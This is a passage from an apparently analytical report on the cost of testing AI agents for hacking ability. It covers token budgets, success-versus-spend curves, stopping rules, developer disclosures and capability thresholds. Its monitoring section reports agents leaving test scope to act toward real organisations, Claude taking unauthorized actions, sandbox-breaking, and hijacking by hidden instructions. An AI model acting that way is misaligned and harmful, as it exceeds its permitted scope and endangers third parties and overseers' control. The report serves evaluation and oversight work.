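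| 50M to 100M | 30.0% to 35.4% | $14,300 | $740 |
| 100M to 200M | 35.4% to 40.8% | $26,200 | $1,370 |
| 200M to 400M | 40.8% to 46.2% | $47,900 | $2,500 |

Each step adds slightly less than twice the cost of the step before, because runs that have already succeeded add no further cost. The increase is steeper over larger steps. Going from 5 million to 50 million tokens adds 18 points for about $14,500, and the next 18 points cost about $111,000.

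Continuing the unfinished runs would replace a projection with a measurement. At these prices, continuing them to 100 million tokens would cost about $28,000 for the invented agent that solved 20% of its tasks within 10 million. That is a lot for a university group, but not for a company deciding whether to release a model.

### Time, environments and staff

Even testers with enough money may not get the results in time. In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how fast they can use it.

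If that limit is 1 million tokens a minute and the average run uses 8 million, the 355 runs would take about two days. If every run used all 50 million tokens, they would take 12 days, and sharing the connection equally with another tester would double that.

A faster connection would not shorten a single long attack much, such as GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, because each command depends on the result of the one before. A tester with three days could start many such runs at once but would have no time to fix a fault and repeat them. If the deadline stops a run, the evaluator should report the deadline as a cap in hours.

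AISI notes that test environments will also have to support stable sessions over long periods. If faults occur at random, once every 200 hours on average, they will interrupt about 7% of 15.4-hour runs and 19% of 42.6-hour runs. The evaluator must pay to repeat each interrupted run unless the system regularly saves the state of both the agent and the simulated network.

Someone also has to read the logs to check for cheating, faults and mistakes in the scoring. At half an hour per run, reading the logs of 355 runs takes about 178 hours and costs $10,650 at $60 an hour, three times the bill for tokens. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely, which should reduce the time but not eliminate it.

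Creating new tasks may cost more than running the evaluation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could already solve nearly all of AISI's longest CTFs at a low cap, so raising the cap would reveal little about such models. Evaluators need harder tasks to measure how a larger budget affects success.

Harder ranges take staff time to build. If four people each earning $100,000 a year took three months to build a range, their salaries would come to $100,000. By comparison, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $6,700 at the median prices.

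Realistic software flaws can be even more expensive. A customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that the company would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before the first run.

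### Monitoring and containment

Evaluators also have to keep agents inside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the scope of the test and acted towards real people and organisations. AISI's investigation has found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July 2026, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but it could have acted sooner with live monitoring.

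AISI lists the difficulty of the task among the factors that led agents to go out of scope, along with an error in some prompts that made agents believe they could not succeed within the rules. It does not blame the length of the runs. Some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards unacceptable methods. This especially matters for success-versus-spend curves because, under a high cap, most of the extra tokens go to agents that have not found a permitted solution. Reviewing the log afterwards may be enough for a one-hour run, but it is too late for a two-day run.

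AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume. With support from the NCSC, several teams had tightened internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

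Developers face the same costs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs, found three incidents, and paused the affected evaluations while it added safeguards. At one minute per run, human review would have taken 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them.

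In November 2026, the Australian government published guidance for such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or the model's own safeguards.

The cost of live monitoring depends on how much the monitor reads. A monitoring model that rereads the whole history at every step would process about as many tokens as the agent and could double the bill. Reading only the latest step would be far cheaper, but the monitor might miss an action that looks harmless out of context. Someone must also be available to respond. Paying one person $60 an hour to watch a 42.6-hour run would cost about $2,560, six times the median price of the run, although the same person could watch many runs at once.

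### Ways to spend less

The safest way to reduce token use is to end a CTF run as soon as the agent captures the flag. In the invented example with five runs capped at 50 million tokens each, this cuts the total from 250 million tokens to 123.4 million without changing the curve. It requires a reliable check for cheating, because an agent that cheated to get the flag might have found a real solution if the run had continued.

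Stopping repeat runs of a task after the first success is riskier. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, and the evaluator allows up to five runs per task but stops at the first success. The evaluator records a success rate of 100% for a task solved on the first run, 50% for one solved on the second, and so on. Over many such tasks, the average recorded rate would be about 20%, about twice the true rate.

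AISI's optstop software handles repeats more carefully. It uses a statistical model that allows for unequal numbers of runs and stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports savings of 57% to 97% of planned runs in nine settings, on public tests of skills such as mathematics and writing. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, describes a typical plan of 200 tasks with ten repeats each. An evaluator who had planned only five repeats would have fewer runs to cut.

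Rare successes are the main danger, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. For hacking, that threshold may be too low, because an attacker who can retry cheaply may care about a rate of 2% or 3%. A narrow range of success rates can also mean a wide range of costs. At $10 a run, a success rate between 1% and 5% means an expected cost per success between $200 and $1,000. Evaluators who want to estimate cost per success should therefore set the required precision as a ratio, not in percentage points.

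Precision should also depend on the question. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that ranking models, choosing a model and tracking its development need different amounts of data, so a fixed number of tests can be wasteful for one purpose and unreliable for another. Finding which of two models is better at a given spending cap may take few runs, while estimating what an attacker would pay for a rare success takes many.

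### Reserving the highest caps

Another option is to run every task at a low cap and raise the cap only for tasks that no run has solved. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a similar feature of Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, which can skip tasks with consistent results and concentrate on those near the limit of a model's ability.

This can make the curve understate or overstate the gain from a larger budget. A task solved in one of five low-cap runs would keep its score of 20%, even if the agent would have solved it every time with more tokens. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task at the low cap fails all five runs about a third of the time. If the evaluator then makes new runs with a high cap, some will succeed by luck within the low cap, and the curve will wrongly show those successes as gains from the larger budget.

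Continuing the unfinished runs avoids the mistaken credit, and continuing only a random sample of them can save money. If 100 runs are unfinished at 10 million tokens, continuing all of them to 50 million takes up to 4 billion tokens. Continuing 25 chosen at random takes up to 1 billion, and each success among them counts as four. The estimate is right on average, but its margin of error is twice as large.

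### Stopping runs that will not finish

An evaluator can also try to predict which runs will reach the cap and stop them early. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program trained on records of earlier runs. After each call to the model, the program forecasts how many more tokens the run will use, and it stops the run if the forecast plus the tokens already used exceeds the cap.

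The forecast accounts for the agent rereading its history. If a step adds *g* tokens to the history and *n* calls follow, it adds about *ng* tokens to the later bill. A file listing of 5,000 tokens would therefore add 500,000 tokens over the next 100 calls, unless the scaffold condensed it.

Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on software tasks at seven caps. On average, their program used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed cap would have, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The reduction was 34.6% at the tightest cap and 7.8% at the loosest, where fewer runs would have exceeded the limit.

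The result doesn't show that hacking scores would stay the same if the program were used. The replay did not measure how many tasks the agent solved, and a run could reach its recorded end with a wrong answer. Even the loosest cap, about 604,000 tokens, was roughly one eightieth of AISI's CTF cap. The program also needs examples of the kind of task it is forecasting. On unfamiliar tasks, its error after a completed call was 47% higher than when a language model made the forecast itself. With 20 tasks of the new kind to learn from, the error was 15% lower.

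For a success-versus-spend curve, the worst error would be to stop an agent just before it recovered. A program trained on older models' runs might make this error often, because newer models make better use of long runs. The lost successes would come mostly from the right-hand end of the curve, making it look flatter than it is. To estimate how many successes the rule is missing, the evaluator can let a random sample of the runs marked for stopping, say one in ten, continue to the cap.

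### Minimum informative budgets

Evaluators could avoid much of this expense by setting a lower cap if they knew that a higher one would reveal nothing new. AISI is developing minimum informative budgets, which would mark the point where more spending stops extending what a model can do. It already reserves very large budgets for the hardest tasks.

Finding the right budget still requires some runs beyond it. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who compared results at 10 and 20 million would have seen no increase in completed attacks and might have chosen the lower budget.

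The budget needed also depends on the tasks and the model, so a budget that was sufficient for one model may be too small for its successor. Reliability can also keep rising after reach stops growing. That improvement would matter to an attacker with one chance, so AISI's plan to report both measures against budget is better than relying on reach alone. Projecting from cheap runs costs less than doing expensive ones, but the results are less certain.

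### What smaller evaluators can do

Measuring full curves arguably favours rich institutions. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Testing ten models with three scaffolds for $106,500 would take about 1% of CAISI's annual funding, but a small research group might not be able to afford it.

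But publishing a curve up to an affordable cap costs almost nothing extra. A group that can afford only 2 million tokens per run already has logs of how many tokens each success took. Two models might both solve 20% of the tasks within that cap, but one might make all its progress in the first 500,000 tokens while the other is still improving at the end. A single score at the cap would hide this difference, while the curve would show that the second model is worth testing with a larger budget.

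The low-budget curve can't show how much either model would gain from that longer test, so the objection applies more to measuring large budgets than to reporting small ones. Small groups could share their logs and tasks with a larger evaluator, which could extend the most informative runs.

Access to the models is a separate barrier. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily and have to stay on good terms with them. Even AISI's funding doesn't guarantee access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

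Small groups can test downloadable models without a developer's permission, but they still need secure environments. A group that can't monitor its agents for two days should set a cap low enough to supervise every run and publish the curve up to that cap.

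## What developers and governments report

AI developers and government institutes can afford long runs and could plot success against spending from their logs, but most of their public reports give only a success rate. When Irregular criticised this practice in December 2025, it named two exceptions, both of them system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the success rate on CyberGym, a public cyber benchmark, along with the mean cost of a run and of a successful run. An update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

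Anthropic's three numbers are more informative than OpenAI's single price. Readers can use them to calculate the expected cost per success, and can also see how often the model succeeded and how much of the money was spent on failed runs.

### Five tests from 2026

Later reports differ widely in what they disclose. The table includes two tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): ExploitGym, where agents try to turn 869 known flaws into working attacks, and an attack on a widely used browser. It also includes the three suites in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the largest of which is FrontierCyber. The table's last two entries are sets of runs on The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published one set in a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other set comes from AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models.

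| Test | Cap per run | Runs | Scaffold | Cost | Success against spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym | a token limit, size not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | success rate against output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra against a browser | not stated | not stated | Codex, with up to 64 subagents | not stated | none |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber and two other suites | not stated | not stated | not stated | per success, about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's | none |
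| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 100M tokens | 10 | not stated | not stated | none |
| GLM-5.2 and others on The Last Ones | 100M tokens | 10 per model | not stated | $1.19 to $85 per full run | average steps against tokens |

None of these reports estimates what its results would be at an attacker's budget. However, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and lists longer runs among the changes that could raise them.

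AISI's curve shows that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A single figure at 100 million tokens would not show that early pace. AISI can't tell from the curve whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

OpenAI's ExploitGym curve is harder to use because it counts output tokens but not the history an agent rereads, which can make up much of the bill. It is also unclear from the written description whether the curve shows how many challenges the agent had solved after each number of tokens or compares several settings for how much the model reasons. An attacker deciding whether to let a run continue needs the first kind of curve.

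OpenAI gives a clearer account of spending for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software without its source code. OpenAI gave each model four attempts at 262 challenges and added up the tokens from all four. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% with about a quarter of the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve 68.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore used nearly six times as many output tokens per solved challenge.

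AISI reports that a full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI allowed five attempts per task but doesn't specify whether the price covers one attempt or all five. Opus 4.6's cost per success would be $15.17 if it covers one and about $3 if it covers all five, but the ratio between the two models' costs is the same either way.

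### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

The browser attack was part of the evidence for OpenAI's most serious cyber rating. OpenAI's experts supervised the test for safety but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts later discovered that the version of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

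The cost of those 41 hours depends on how many subagents were running, and the main agent could use up to 64. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, 41 hours would cost about $410 for one agent and about $26,000 for 64 agents running the whole time. An amateur with $1,000 could pay $410, but $26,000 would take the resources of a criminal syndicate.

Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven in the hardest category. Irregular's targets may have been harder than OpenAI's, or OpenAI may have spent much more on each one. Neither report gives the spending figures that would help tell which. Irregular itself had called it essential for evaluators to state how much they spent on any task a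 model never solved.

The cost comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Irregular put GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Irregular writes that successful runs were substantially less expensive, which could refer to a different quantity, because the cost of a successful run excludes spending on failed runs. The two measures can differ more than a hundredfold, as they did on the network challenge in Irregular's original proposal.

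Even if both statements refer to cost per success, much of the saving may come from greater reliability. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If cost per success on that suite fell to a third, the mean cost of a run fell by only about a quarter. The comparison also assumes that both models' tokens cost the same, and an attacker would save nothing if GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost three times as much.

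### Claude models and their budgets

Anthropic reports that it gave every model a budget of 300 turns and the same scaffold on ExploitBench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one version, the scaffold warned agents that were about to run out of turns and encouraged those that stopped early to continue. Comparing results from this version and the standard one can show how much of a low score comes from agents that quit with turns unused.

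Agents with the same 300-turn cap can still spend very different amounts. An agent that rereads 130,000 tokens each turn would use 39 million tokens over 300 turns, while one that keeps its history to 10,000 tokens would use 3 million.

The number of attempts also affects the results. Anthropic made three for each version, while OpenAI makes five and gives credit for any stage of an attack that the model reaches at least once. Under that rule, a model that reaches a stage in 20% of its attempts would receive credit for it 67% of the time with five attempts and 49% of the time with three.

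Published results for Anthropic's newest model include less about spending. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, but gives no budget for either. It also quotes Mozilla's Brian Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox. If the newer search cost twice as much, the yield per dollar would be unchanged. That would still be an achievement, because earlier searches had already removed the easier bugs.

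OpenAI and Anthropic already report how attack success varies with the attacker's effort when their own model is the target. OpenAI plots how often a model resists all *n* attempts to get past its safeguards, and calls *n* the attacker's budget. Anthropic (2026) reports how often attackers can hijack a model with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also gives results for one and ten attempts. The same format would work for attacks that the model carries out.

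### What a Kimi K3 attack might cost

The joint British and American assessment describes Kimi K3 as significantly below the leading models. On The Last Ones, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the stage that gives an attacker control of the target, while the leading models did so on about half the tasks.

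Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. CAISI doesn't report the cost, but Kimi K3 cost about $0.45 per million tokens in Vals AI's CyberBench results. At that rate, a full run of 100 million tokens would cost roughly $45, and ten runs $450. One success in ten runs is weak evidence about the true success rate, so the 95% interval for the cost per finished attack is wide, from about $100 to $18,000.

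A model well behind the leading models may therefore carry out a complete attack on a small, undefended network for a few hundred dollars. That matters more to the network's owner than the model's rank, particularly since Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Thresholds that name no budget

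Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected the cyber thresholds of six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The thresholds refer to the attacker's skill, the target's defences, or how much of the attack the model can do alone, and none includes a spending level. Microsoft's highest level mentions a "well-resourced" attacker but gives no amount.

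A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Read literally, "can" sets no limit on cost, so a success at any cost would count, and no number of failures would show that a model is below the threshold. In practice, the developer has to stop testing at some point, and the amount it spent becomes an unstated part of the threshold.

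A test run on a limited budget gives a lower bound on a model's ability. That is enough to show that a model meets a capability threshold, because a larger budget would not undo its successes. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra and was tightening security. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold.

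A larger budget could overturn a decision that a model falls short of a capability tier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic decided Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second cyber tier, which requires fully autonomous operations, new offensive capabilities and the ability to adapt in order to persist. Thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. A useful answer would give a success rate and the budget at which Anthropic would measure it.

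Cost is already part of the reasoning behind these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a model as critical when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. OpenAI also considers whether GPT-6 Astra lowers the cost of attacks such as a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. Showing that a model reduces the resources an attack takes requires pricing the attack both with and without the model.

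Irregular proposes spending on an evaluation in proportion to the damage it might help prevent. Continuing a suite's unfinished runs to 100 million tokens might cost $28,000, which by that standard is small compared with a multibillion-dollar loss.

### A 20% threshold

AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million shows how much an unstated budget can matter. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of its runs. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens, the model reaches that threshold at about 13.8 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would not trigger the safeguards.

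Following the same rule, a developer with a cap of 10 million would measure 17.5% and release the model without the safeguards, while one with a cap of 25 million would measure 24.6% and add them. The first developer also couldn't be confident that the model was below the line, because 355 runs would leave a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The rule would also have to specify how many runs count. At 2.5 million tokens per run, the model succeeds about 6.7% of the time. Four such runs use 10 million tokens in total. They would solve 24% of the tasks if all tasks were equally hard, but only 6.7% if the model solved the same ones every time.

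Setting the budget in dollars brings the rule closer to what attackers face, but a price cut can then change the result. At $2.30 per million tokens, $10 buys 4.3 million tokens, which gives an 11% success rate. If the price fell by just over two thirds, the same model would cross the threshold. That is reasonable because the attack would have become cheaper, but the developer would have to check the threshold again after the price change as well as before release.

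### The case for one simple number

Regulators applying a rule eventually need a yes-or-no answer, and a success rate at a fixed budget provides one. It is easy to check, and it lets regulators compare developers that would otherwise set their own budgets. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of standard scaffolds and prompts already makes results hard to compare between companies. Irregular criticizes success rates but accepts that they remain an intuitive way to tell the public how well a model performs.

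A common budget cap would also remove the temptation to choose a budget that produces a convenient score. A high score can help a company sell a security tool, and a low one can help it avoid stricter safeguards. Anthropic has promoted Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering and also judged it to be below its second cyber tier. The two statements are compatible, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose budgets to suit either, but readers can't rule that out without knowing the budgets.

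A curve can meet most of these needs if every developer marks the same budgets on it, such as 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens. A regulator could base its rule on one of these budgets and still see the results at the others. It could then notice if a model solved few tasks within the official cap but many soon after it, which a single score wouldn't show. For the scores to be comparable, developers would also need to use the same tasks, similar scaffolds and the same number of attempts.

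A fixed budget is still useful for comparing models over time, and AISI keeps its low cap so that time horizons remain measurable and comparable. But a low score under such a cap is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker may be willing to spend far more.

### Could published costs help attackers?

An attacker could use a detailed cost curve to choose a model and decide when to abandon a run. This information has some value, since stopping runs early might have saved most of the cost of a success on Irregular's network challenge.

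But an attacker could learn much of this from public price lists and a few trial runs, and the best stopping point on a test suite may not suit a real target. Most defenders don't run attacks, so they would find the same figures harder to obtain. Irregular argues that knowing the cost of each kind of attack helps defenders decide which defences to strengthen first.

The risk is greater when a figure identifies a target. If an evaluator reported that an agent had used an unfixed flaw to break into a named database for $200, attackers would learn where to look and roughly how much to spend. Irregular withholds the technical details of flaws that may still exist in real systems, and OpenAI also withholds the names of the products. OpenAI could still have published how many tokens the browser attack took, because that number would not have identified the browser or the flaw.
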